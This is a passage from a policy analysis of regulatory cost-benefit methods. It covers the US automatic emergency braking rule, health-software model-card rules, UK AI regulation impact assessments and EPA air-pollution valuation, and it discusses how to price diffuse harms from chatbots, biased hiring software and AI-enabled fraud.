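Since Congress had ordered a rule, NHTSA could not choose to do nothing. What it could still decide was how much the brakes had to do, and it considered four versions:

1. braking for vehicles ahead only
2. the same, plus braking for pedestrians in daylight
3. braking for vehicles, and for pedestrians in daylight and darkness (the version it chose)
4. the same, plus braking for pedestrians when the car is turning

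The agency's figures show why the rule covers pedestrians as well as vehicles. Multiplying the pedestrian deaths and injuries it would prevent by the values in the table gives $3.6 billion, or about $2.4 billion after discounting at 7 percent. Leaving pedestrians out would have given up those benefits to save at most $354 million, the rule's entire cost. The actual saving would have been much smaller because the same cameras and radar detect both vehicles and pedestrians. A daylight-only rule would have missed the hours when about three quarters of the pedestrian deaths happen.

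These options differ in which crashes the brakes must handle, but the carmakers mainly objected to how well the brakes must handle them. They could accept a rule that allowed a collision at higher speeds as long as the car had slowed enough to make serious injury unlikely, and several wanted the US to adopt the United Nations standard on AEB. NHTSA replied that a weaker standard would substantially reduce the benefits. That is plausible, since deaths cluster at higher speeds, but the strict and lenient versions needed the same comparison of extra lives saved and extra cost as the four options.

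### What the carmakers disputed

Carmakers supported AEB but objected that avoiding all contact at high speed was impracticable, that requiring it would cause more false braking and could make cars unstable, and that NHTSA was wrong to assume that most vehicles already had the hardware. They argued that some electrical systems could not handle the extra sensors and processing, and asked for as much as eight years to comply. Safety groups wanted a shorter deadline, and Consumer Reports proposed one year for most of the requirements and two for avoiding pedestrians in the dark.

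NHTSA made several concessions in the final rule. Its proposal had counted only software costs, and the final version added the cost of the radar for 5 percent of vehicles, partly after a discussion with the parts supplier Bosch. The proposal had no upper limit on the speeds at which the brakes must work, and the final rule set limits of 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA also extended the deadline from three or four years to five, ending in September 2029, with another year for small manufacturers. The law normally requires a safety standard to take effect within a year, so NHTSA had to justify the wait, and it argued that forcing redesigns outside the normal product cycle would raise costs significantly.

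The cost objection does little to weaken the result. If every new vehicle needed the extra radar, instead of one in twenty, the yearly cost would rise to about $1.7 billion, or $107 per vehicle, but the net benefit at a 7 percent discount rate would still be about $4.5 billion. The rule would break even at a cost of about $390 per vehicle.

Feasibility is the better objection, because a cost estimate is of little use if nobody can yet build the product. NHTSA acknowledged that most vehicles on sale did not meet the standard and called its requirements "technology-forcing", which fits poorly with an estimate of $18 for software. Its 2023 tests of six recent models had mixed results. A Toyota Corolla stopped before hitting a stationary target at every speed tested, up to 50 mph, but at 50 mph it hit a slowing target in three of five runs.

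### Lawsuit, freeze and a later deadline

Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024, and in November the agency made some clarifications. These left the standard largely unchanged, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents every major US carmaker except Tesla, then announced in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that it was suing to have the rule repealed. Noble reported that the alliance's chief executive had called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible".

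On 20 January 2025, three days after the suit, the new Trump administration froze pending rules, and NHTSA (2025) postponed the effective date of the November clarifications. By 2026 the Transportation Department's published agenda included changes to the compliance date and the tests, according to the law firm Sidley.

NHTSA announced the change on 24 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, and the public will have 60 days to comment. It would move the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. NHTSA's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

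Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quoted a safety group that responded by calling the delay unnecessary. The group also found it odd that the department would delay the technology while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

On the 2024 figures, building two model years of vehicles to the old level of performance would lead to up to 724 more deaths and 48,600 more injuries over the vehicles' lifetimes, a net loss of $11.6 billion to $14.5 billion. These are upper limits because NHTSA expected many models to comply before the deadline as carmakers redesigned them, and models that can comply early could still do so under a later deadline. The figures also depend on the brakes working as well as NHTSA expected in 2024, which the new tests call into question. To defend the delay in cost-benefit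 terms, NHTSA would need to show that the strict standard saves fewer lives than it thought, or costs far more. Its request for data on practicability and false braking is a start.

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that the 20 carmakers had kept the last part of their 2016 promise, which covered heavy pickups and vans. Nearly every new light vehicle now has AEB, as NHTSA's baseline assumed, so the remaining dispute is over how well it must perform.

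### The inputs that a full calculation needs

Any agency can look up a VSL and a discount rate. The rest has to come from the subject of the rule, and NHTSA had four things that the analyst of any other AI rule can be asked to produce:

- A count of past deaths and injuries. Police had recorded the crashes for years, in enough detail for NHTSA to pick out the ones that AEB could affect. Crash totals also change slowly enough for the 2016 to 2019 average to serve as a forecast.
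- A tested effect. Researchers could run a car at a dummy on a track, and compare the crash records of cars with and without AEB. This input has proved weaker than it looked, since the 2025 models fell short at the speeds that matter most.
- A known price. Suppliers already sold the radar, and carmakers already wrote the software. NHTSA's estimate could be several times too low without changing the answer.
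- A known date of effect. NHTSA knew when carmakers had to comply and roughly how long cars last, so it could place the benefits in time and discount them. The date may now slip by two years, but an analyst can still calculate what the slip would cost.

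## What have governments counted in the AI rules they have written?

Most agencies that have written AI rules had an estimate of compliance costs but lacked the other three inputs that NHTSA had for automatic braking. Before a duty exists, an agency can estimate how many hours a company will spend on it. But no equivalent of the police crash record exists for patients harmed by bad predictions or job applicants rejected by faulty algorithms. The fullest examples are a British attempt to compare whole systems of AI regulation and the analyses of two American rules on medical software.

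### A label for predictive medical software

Hospitals and clinics keep patients' files in electronic health record software. Many of these products also predict outcomes, such as which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification program for this software. Certification is voluntary, but Healthcare Dive notes that it lets products qualify for incentives in federal programs, so hundreds of developers take part.

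In January 2024 ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a rule known as HTI-1. It requires developers of certified products to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including what data a tool learned from and whether anyone tested it for fairness. Officials came to call this information a "model card". Developers must also manage the risks of their tools, review that work every year and publish a summary. ONC justified the rule by citing a lack of information in the market.

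ONC based its cost estimate on hours of work. It expected the new duties to affect 301 products and priced an hour of a software developer's time at $127.82, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overheads.

| Work for each product | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Update decision-support tools to use more kinds of data and offer predictive tools | 1,000 hours | 1,600 hours |
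| Let users give feedback on conventional, non-predictive tools | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Build a way to record, change and read model cards | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Write the first cards and risk reviews for existing tools | 0 hours | 2,170 hours |
| Keep cards and reviews up to date, each year | 0 hours | 1,085 hours |

The zeros are for developers who supply no predictive tools of their own. Multiplying the hours by the wage and the number of products gives a one-off cost of $85 million to $260 million, then up to $42 million a year. HTI-1 also updates the standards for exchanging health records, and ONC put the cost of the whole rule at $914 million. If developers pass on all of that cost, the average hospital pays up to $65,217 and the average clinical practice up to $2,170.

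ONC rejected two alternatives on qualitative grounds. It argued that setting performance or design standards for the models would cost far more and suit a fast-changing field badly. It also argued that a voluntary database would attract few developers, because those with weak models would stay out. It settled on a compromise that requires developers to provide some facts, such as a tool's intended use. They must provide others, such as the results of tests on outside data, only if they exist, and must otherwise mark them as missing.

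The benefits depend on a hospital reading the card, then buying a better tool or using its current one more carefully, and then treating some patients earlier, so that fewer of them die or fall seriously ill. For the last part of that chain, ONC cited research on sepsis, including work on its costs and a study of how a prediction algorithm affected deaths and length of stay in US hospitals. Studies like these measure how a tool affects patients, but not whether a label leads hospitals to better tools.

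Several commenters asked ONC to add patient-level measures to the analysis. ONC declined, replying that effects on patients depend more on how a hospital uses the software than on how a developer builds it, and that separating the two was difficult and out of scope. This reply has some merit, because a model card does nothing until someone reads it and acts on it, whereas automatic brakes work even if the driver knows nothing about them. But ONC adopted the duty so that clinicians would choose and use better tools, and it is hard to judge such a duty without looking at patients. ONC acknowledged that it could quantify few benefits for some parts of the rule and still concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs.

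At about $13 million per statistical life, the label would have had to prevent about 20 deaths to justify the high estimate of its one-off cost, and about three a year to justify the high estimate of its yearly cost. ONC counted about 4,600 hospitals using certified software, so anything that noticeably improved sepsis care would prevent enough deaths to justify the cost. It is unclear whether a label would do so, and within two years ONC was citing the lack of evidence as a reason to drop it.

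### The proposal to drop the label

The model-card duty took effect at the start of 2025. That December the same office, by then under the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, proposed a rule called HTI-5. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the rule would eliminate 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One revision would remove the model card. The public had until 27 February 2026 to comment, according to Nelson Mullins (2025).

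HHS estimates that HTI-5 would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average. At the hourly cost ONC used in 2024, those hours are worth about $179 million.

Only part of the saving can come from the model card. On the 2024 estimates, keeping cards and risk reviews up to date takes at most about 327,000 hours a year across all 301 products, less than a quarter of the total saving. Most of the work on the label was one-off, and developers who have already done it cannot get those hours back. To judge the label separately from the rest of the package, an analysis of HTI-5 therefore has to use the hours needed to maintain it, which are far fewer than it took to introduce.

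*HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, gives the office's two reasons for removing the label, which are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. It is fair to ask for evidence of clinical utility when a requirement is costly, but doing so is hard to reconcile with ONC's position in 2024. If nobody can separate the effect of software on patients from the effect of how hospitals use it, then no label could demonstrate clinical utility, and the lack of proof is little evidence about whether this one works. It would be easier to find out whether hospitals changed which tools they bought, or switched any off, once the labels appeared.

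The regulatory budget makes this kind of repeal easier, since an agency can count the hours saved towards its cap.

### Three British options, all with a net cost

In March 2023, Britain put figures on alternative systems for regulating AI across the whole economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three options with a baseline in which Britain makes no new rules while the European Union passes its AI Act. The figures are in millions of pounds over ten years, with a discount rate of 3.5 percent.

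| Option | Costs | Benefits in money | Net | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing regulators apply voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| 2. Existing regulators have a duty to consider the principles, with central support | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| 3. A new AI regulator enforces binding requirements like the EU's | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

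All three lose money, so on the net figures alone Britain should have done nothing. The department preferred option 2.

The department's preference for option 2 implies a rough price for safety. Option 2 costs £183.5 million more than option 1 and adds nothing to the monetised benefits, but it raises the ratings for reduced harm and clarity for businesses from "low" to "medium". The department therefore treated those two improvements as worth at least £183.5 million, equivalent to preventing about 90 deaths over ten years at the British value of roughly £2 million per death prevented. Moving from "medium" to "high" would have cost another £7.2 billion, equivalent to preventing around 3,600 deaths, and the department judged it not worth the money. Nobody wrote down either price, and it would have been useful for ministers to see them.

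Compliance makes up £6.7 billion of option 3's £7.6 billion cost. Another £484 million is profit that firms lose when the regulator bans their systems, and £34 million is the cost of the time staff spend reading the new rules. Most of the rest is government spending on regulation.

The department calculated the compliance figure by multiplying a cost per AI system by the number of systems. Under option 3, it used £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a less risky one that deals directly with people. It took its modelling largely from the European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act and the study behind it. It had no comparable source for the other two options, so it assumed that firms would spend a tenth as much per system.

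The department also assumed that 40 percent of businesses that use AI would have to act under option 3, and only 10 percent under option 2. The 40 percent is roughly the share that mainly develop their AI in-house. Together, the two assumptions make option 3 forty times as expensive as option 2 for businesses that use AI, at £512.8 million against £12.8 million in 2023. These businesses also account for about nine tenths of option 3's compliance costs that year, and companies that sell AI pay the rest. So the gap between the preferred option and the strict one depends mainly on how many ordinary firms the law would cover, and a narrower law might have closed much of it. The department did not estimate the cost of a version of option 3 that exempted low-stakes in-house systems.

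The only benefit in the money column is extra demand for AI products, on the theory that regulation makes people trust AI and buy more of it. For options 1 and 2, the main part of the calculation for 2023 was:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The first number is the rise in public trust on a five-point scale, as estimated by experts the government consulted. The 40 percent is the share of perceived risk that AI regulation could affect. The 0.12 links perceived risk to people's intention to buy and comes from a study of online shopping. The last two are the revenue of the AI sector and its assumed profit margin. The department acknowledged that this chain of estimates was weak and that there was no data for some steps, including the starting level of trust.

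The larger problem, which better numbers would not fix, is that the £2.7 million is profit for AI companies. The department rated the harm to a person whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a job or a loan only as "low", "medium" or "high", in another column. It also left out a second gain to business that it had roughly estimated. It thought clearer regulation might add £2 billion to £4 billion a year to spending on AI by 2025. Even if only a tenth of that were a real gain, it would far exceed the cost of option 2.

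The government replied to the consultation in February 2024, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) includes an annex on the evidence people submitted about the impact assessment.

### What the government's consultants could not price

Some of these gaps come from research the government commissioned. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) models two designs, a central AI regulator with rules much like the EU's and existing regulators adapting their own rules. It estimates how each would affect the revenue of British AI firms between 2023 and 2032.

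Bans caused the largest loss under both designs, even though they affected fewer firms than the high-risk requirements did. This is partly because the model removes a whole firm when the regulator bans one of its products and assumes that the firm has average revenue, whereas compliance costs drive out only the firms that earn least. The loss from bans is much smaller in the official assessment, which counted lost profit instead of lost revenue. The department's figure was £484 million at a profit margin of 10 percent, equivalent to about £4.8 billion in lost revenue, the measure Frontier used. Lost revenue exaggerates the loss to the banned firms, which no longer have to pay for staff and computers, but Frontier used it as a stand-in for the value that customers place on the products.

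The sector-by-sector design lost less revenue, partly because of the assumptions Frontier made. To model investors' nervousness about new rules, for example, it took the rise in an index of policy uncertainty in the month that the EU's data protection law took effect, applied it to the central regulator, and applied half of it to the sectoral design. Where it lacked published research, it relied on conversations with 14 AI firms, one regulator and two experts. Firms are the best source on their own costs, but they have a reason to emphasize them and are a poor source on harms to other people.

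Frontier judged it impossible to estimate how many bad outcomes either design would prevent, or even which would prevent more. It warned against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone, because they leave out the main purpose of regulation, preventing harm. It also observed that the European Commission's assessment had focused mainly on regulatory costs. That assessment compared five possible regimes before settling on the risk-based approach of the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Britain's assessment borrowed the Commission's cost estimates.

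Frontier gave one illustration of what prevented harm might be worth. A 2018 study by the Centre for Economics and Business Research put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1 percent of that discrimination, and regulation cut it by 10 percent, the benefit would be £127 million, which Frontier rounded to £100 million. The department reprinted the example as a case study but did not include it in any of its totals.

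Adding the £100 million would have changed the result for the preferred option. If it recurs every year for ten years, it is worth about £830 million at the department's discount rate, which is more than twice the cost of option 2 but only a ninth of the cost of option 3. The department was right to be wary, because both percentages are guesses, and halving either one brings the benefit down to about the cost of option 2. Also, nearly all of the £127 billion is the cost of discrimination against women, much of which has little to do with software. But the department did include another guess in its total, the forecast that a new law would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

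For other harms, Frontier could find monetary values but no quantities. British guidance on discrimination claims, for instance, gives £900 to £8,600 for a minor, isolated incident and £25,700 to £42,900 for a more serious one. To estimate a rule's benefit, an analyst would also need to know how many incidents it prevents, and that number is unknown.

### An assessment with no totals

The UK government's later *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of its options for whether, and under what conditions, AI developers may train models on copyrighted works. It also no longer names a preferred option, although the consultation had preferred a copyright exception for text and data mining that would let rights holders opt out. The assessment attributes both decisions to rapid changes in the evidence and the international situation.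 The government promised a full assessment alongside any future legislation.

Giving no estimate has the advantage that nobody can quote a net loss from the document, as they could quote the £7.5 billion from the 2023 one. But a minister choosing between the options learns less about how much is at stake, and rights holders and developers have no estimate to check or dispute. Partial figures with the missing items listed beside them would serve all of them better, as long as nobody adds up the figures and calls the result the net benefit.

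### The analyses side by side

| Measure | What officials or consultants put a number on | What they handled in words or ratings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, model cards for predictive medical software (US, 2024) | Developers' hours and wages; $914 million for the whole rule | Alternatives to the label; effects on patients ruled out of scope in reply to comments, though ONC cited sepsis research | Model-card duty took effect at the start of 2025 |
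| HTI-5, removal of the model card (US, 2025) | 1.4 million hours saved in the first year, for the whole proposal | The label's clinical value | Proposed; comments closed February 2026 |
| Options for AI regulation (UK, 2023) | Costs of £203 million to £7.6 billion; extra demand for AI of £36 million to £57 million | Reduced harm, clearer rules, better-informed consumers | Government response published February 2024 |
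| Frontier Economics' evidence for those options (UK, 2023) | Lost revenue, regulators' costs, gains from trust; a £100 million illustration on discrimination | Harm prevented, effects on trade | Used in the government's assessment |
| Copyright and AI (UK) | No monetised costs or benefits | Likely costs and benefits of each option | No preferred option; full assessment to accompany any legislation |

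In the first four rows, the most detailed numbers are for what companies would spend, save or lose. Where analysts did put money on a benefit of regulation, as with British consumers' trust, they usually measured it as income for the AI industry. People whom the rules might protect from illness, unfair treatment or deception mostly appear in the last column before the status. This is largely because wages and hours are on record and prevented harm is not. Whether this amounts to a bias against AI rules depends on how decision-makers use the numbers. ONC in 2024 and the British government in 2023 each preferred a measure whose value they could not show in money.

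The copyright assessment breaks the pattern by putting no monetary value on either costs or benefits. HTI-1 departs from it in a smaller way, because ONC connected the rule to sepsis, an illness with known costs and death rates. That makes sepsis software the easiest of these cases in which to attempt what NHTSA did for car crashes, but the attempt still needs a measurement of what hospitals do differently when a tool comes with a label.

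## How can a harm be priced when no single victim can be traced to it?

Air pollution is the best-studied diffuse harm, meaning a harm spread thinly over many people, so that it shows up in population statistics but rarely in a provable individual case. Doctors almost never name it on a death certificate, and a London coroner was the first in Britain to list it as a cause of death, in the 2020 ruling on a nine-year-old girl. Yet EPA spent decades estimating how many people air pollution kills, and it valued those deaths at the full VSL in its analyses. Bad advice from chatbots, unfair rejections by hiring software and much AI-assisted fraud are also diffuse harms.

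### From dirty air to dollars

The largest estimates concern fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and get deep into the lungs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Exposure. Analysts use a model of wind and chemistry to predict how far a rule would lower the concentration of particles where people live.
2. Response. Researchers follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner places, allowing for differences such as age, smoking and income. This gives a concentration-response function, a curve that relates the level of a pollutant to the risk of death.
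3. Deaths. Analysts apply the curve to the number of people who already die each year in the places affected.
4. Dollars. They multiply the deaths avoided by the VSL.

In the usual form of the curve, the third step is:

deaths avoided = D × (1 − e^(−βΔx))

Here D is the current number of deaths a year, Δx is the fall in concentration, and β measures how strongly deaths respond to concentration. Suppose 10,000 people die each year in a city, and a rule cuts fine particles by 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. If research shows 8 percent more deaths for every extra 10 micrograms, β is about 0.0077. The rule then prevents about 77 deaths a year, worth about $1 billion at $13 million each. Nobody could name the 77 people, because their deaths would have looked like ordinary heart attacks, strokes and lung disease.

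British officials use the same kind of curve. COMEAP's *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025) gives the current view of the government's expert advisers on its shape.

Full air-quality modelling is slow and costly, so EPA often used an average benefit per ton of pollution avoided instead. EPA (2024) describes how the agency modelled emissions from 21 sectors to calculate these averages. If the cut in the invented city removed 2,000 tons of pollution, each ton would be worth about $500,000. For the next rule on the same sector, an analyst would only need to multiply that figure by the number of tons avoided.

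Air quality rules supplied about two thirds of the monetised benefits of all major federal rules between 2006 and 2016. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, EPA accounted for 71 percent of those benefits, and 95 percent of EPA's share came from air quality rules. When EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles from 12 micrograms to 9 in 2024, it expected net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032 and compliance costs of $590 million, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*.

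### EPA stops putting a value on fine particles

On 12 January 2026 EPA issued a final rule on emissions from new gas-fired turbines, which generate electricity and drive industrial machinery. In the accompanying analysis, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still report tons of emissions, and it described the health effects in words. The 2024 proposal for the same rule had included an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

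EPA argued that its old methods had given the public a "false sense of precision". It said the effects of further pollution cuts became harder to know as the air got cleaner. It especially criticised the benefit-per-ton shortcut, which treats a ton of pollution as equally harmful regardless of where it is emitted. The agency promised to resume monetising once it had enough confidence in the modelling, but gave no date.

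Resources for the Future, a research institute that specialises in environmental economics, published a point-by-point reply. One of its two authors, Bryan Hubbell, had worked at EPA for 27 years.

| EPA's argument | The reply |
|---|---|
| Past analyses gave too little sense of how uncertain the benefits were | EPA has published confidence ranges and alternative estimates for decades, and panels including the National Academies have backed its approach |
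| A single figure misleads when the true value is uncertain | Circular A-4 and EPA's own guidelines both call for a central estimate alongside a range |
| EPA lacks the confidence to put a money value on the deaths | Economists have tested the VSL for about five decades, and a 2025 review by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, compared 277 studies |
| Gains below the national standard are too uncertain to count | The standard is a policy choice, and studies keep finding extra deaths at lower levels |
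| Much of the benefit came from pollutants that a rule did not target | An analysis should count every effect. Congress set the 55 mph speed limit in 1974 to save fuel, and it also cut road deaths |

The reply is right on the main point. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the dollar value blank counts the harm as zero in the total, and the evidence rules out zero. The dispute over concentrations below the standard is closer. EPA acknowledged in 2024 that the shape of the curve was uncertain below about 8 micrograms. But some recent studies suggest that each microgram does more damage at low levels, so the old straight-line estimates could be too high or too low.

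EPA's complaint about the benefit-per-ton shortcut is stronger. A ton of pollution released upwind of Chicago reaches far more people than a ton released in Wyoming, and a national average hides the difference. But the remedy is better modelling or a wider range of estimates.

EPA accepted much more uncertainty when it estimated costs. It had no cost data for the controls that smaller turbines would need, so it used the cost of a catalytic system and noted that this probably overstated the expense. It did not know how many large, efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four every five years. From this it calculated that the rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. This is a reasonable way to handle weak evidence, and EPA could have estimated health effects the same way.

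The missing health figure might have changed the result. Because those large turbines burn less fuel, the rule lets them emit more nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles and ozone. EPA counts the fuel savings over the turbines' full thirty-year lives but reports the extra emissions only up to 2032. It estimates that the turbines built in a single year save $10 million to $21 million after the extra construction cost and emit an extra 47 to 94 tons every year they run. Health damage of about $11,000 per ton would cancel those savings, or about $9,000 per ton at a 7 percent discount rate. The benefit-per-ton figures were meant to show whether the real damage is above or below those amounts.

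Dudley, who directs the GW Regulatory Studies Center, argues in *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that EPA's past estimates tended to exaggerate those benefits, but rejects ignoring them altogether. Dudley wants research on which particles do the harm and a valuation that gives more weight to saving an 8-year-old than an 80-year-old.

The practical effect of the change is less clear. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had lately used monetised benefits mostly to win public and political support, and that leaving them out would probably not change any rule. An EPA spokesperson said that "not monetizing" did not mean "not considering". EPA may not consider cost when setting national air standards, so the dollar figures have no legal role there. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026)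 reports that the 2024 standard for fine particles survived in court in June 2026, after the judges refused the administration's request to strike it down. Other rules lack the bar on considering cost, and for those a published estimate of deaths gives opponents of a repeal evidence to cite.

Researchers outside the government still use the method. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026), Hubbell and two co-authors applied it to the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants. They estimate the lost health benefits at about $780 billion. They expect 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 if EPA also weakens car standards further, as it has planned. For the power plant repeal alone, the lost health benefits are more than twice the savings EPA estimates.

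### Chatbots and suicide

Two of the four steps carry over easily from air pollution to chatbots. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and the VSL is the same as for any other death. Analysts lack a good measure of exposure and have almost no measure of response.

Epidemiologists combine those two inputs in the attributable fraction, the share of all cases of a harm in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure:

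attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed, and RR is the relative risk, which is the exposed people's risk divided by the risk they would have had without the exposure. If the exposure raises risk by 5 percent, RR is 1.05. With the unexposed risk set to 1, the denominator is the population's average risk, and the numerator is the part the exposure adds.

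Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 percent of Americans confide in chatbots and that doing so raises their risk of suicide by 5 percent:

0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.498 percent

That fraction of 49,000 deaths is about 244 a year, worth $3.2 billion at $13 million each. If chatbots instead lower the risk by 5 percent, because they talk some people through a bad night or persuade them to call a crisis line, RR is 0.95, the fraction is −0.503 percent, and chatbots prevent about 246 deaths a year. A change of 0.1 in the relative risk therefore shifts the estimate by 490 deaths and more than $6 billion a year, turning a net cost into a net benefit.

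No study yet comes close to telling those two cases apart. To distinguish a relative risk of 1.05 from 1.00 with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need to know who used chatbots in a population with about 37,000 suicides, which is nine months of suicides in the United States, but coroners do not routinely record chatbot use.

Even a large study would not be enough to show whether a chatbot causes suicides. People may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, so users could die at a higher rate than non-users even if the software helped them. Research on air pollution has a milder version of this problem, since few people choose their air because they are already ill. Air pollution researchers can also measure exposure from monitors near people's homes, and they study deaths from all causes, which are far more common than suicides.

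OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million users at the time. But around 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, so a company with that many users would see many such conversations whether its product helped, harmed or had no effect. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave the response the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. These results measure the replies, but nobody knows how many deaths a better reply prevents.

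The lawsuits provide details that the averages lack. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had pointed him towards help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. Cases like these can establish that a product behaved dangerously, but they cannot be used to estimate relative risk, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

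Surveys and trials tend to detect the benefits. A survey by McBain and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, found that 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and that 93 percent of those users found the advice helpful. In a 210-person trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, depression symptoms fell by about half among people using a purpose-built therapy chatbot. At the national suicide rate, a group that size would have about one suicide every 33 years, so the trial was too small to measure an effect on deaths. It also didn't test the general chatbots that people mostly confide in, which no clinician supervises.

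Medical records may offer a middle route. In a study published in 2026, Danish psychiatrists searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use had possibly made their condition worse. The true number could be much higher, because chatbot use appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician wrote it down.

An analyst may not need to know whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of death to value a rule that makes them respond better in a crisis. If the rule lowers the relative risk by 0.01, it prevents about 49 deaths a year, a benefit of some $640 million, whether the relative risk starts at 1.05 or 0.95. The direction matters for a rule that restricts access. Cutting the share of people exposed from 10 to 5 percent would prevent about 122 deaths a year if the relative risk is 1.05 and cause about 123 if it is 0.95. The present evidence is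 therefore a much weaker basis for keeping people away from chatbots than for requiring safer replies, provided that the requirement does not drive away people whom the chatbots were helping.

### Discrimination by automated decisions

A rejected job applicant rarely knows whether software made the decision, let alone whether it treated them unfairly. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often do not know AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law leave some without redress. The committee received examples of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

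Researchers can measure discrimination without finding a single provable victim, much as they measure harm from pollution. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to large American employers. Without needing any employer to admit anything, they reported in 2022 that distinctively Black names cut the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The same test would work on hiring software and would be cheaper, because a tester can run thousands of applications through a program in an afternoon.

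The number of decisions is harder to get. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to manage applications, but employers need not disclose when AI screens candidates, and no regulator counts the decisions it influences. Without that count, an analyst cannot convert a measured gap into the number of people affected.

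Lost pay has a market price. Suppose AI tools screen a million job applicants from a minority group and cause two in every hundred to miss a reply, for a total of 20,000 lost replies. If one in ten of those replies would have led to a job paying $5,000 a year more than the applicant's next best option, the group loses $10 million a year. But other people got those 2,000 jobs, so a strict cost-benefit analysis treats most of the loss as a transfer. It counts only what employers and the economy lose by hiring less suitable people, which may be very little.

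Some of the remaining harm is medical. If unfair treatment makes people ill, analysts can at least apply the cost-of-illness method.

There is no accepted unit for measuring the insult itself or the wrong of unequal treatment. The British compensation bands mentioned in Section 4 are the nearest thing to a price, but tribunals use them to compensate people who have proved their case. A claimant's award is a poor guide to what a million applicants would each pay to be judged fairly. An agency could survey people about that. If the answer were $20 per applicant, the million applicants in the example would value fair treatment at $20 million, twice the lost pay. The $20 is only illustrative, and agencies have no agreed figure to use instead.

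The baseline matters here too. The employers in the 2022 experiment discriminated under ordinary hiring practices, so a biased tool could still treat applicants better than the recruiters it replaced, and a rule that removed it would then do harm. To find out, an agency would have to send the same test applications to both the software and the recruiters.

### Fraud

Fraud seems easy to price because victims lose a known number of dollars. The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Some cases clearly involve AI. Early that year, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes.

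But criminals seldom disclose their tools, and a victim may not know that a voice on the phone was a clone. Also, fraud that uses AI is not the same as fraud that AI causes, because the caller might have succeeded with a good story and a bad line. The attributable fraction separates the two, with dollars in place of deaths. Suppose AI features in 20 percent of scam attempts and makes an attempt 1.5 times as profitable:

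0.20 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 9.1 percent

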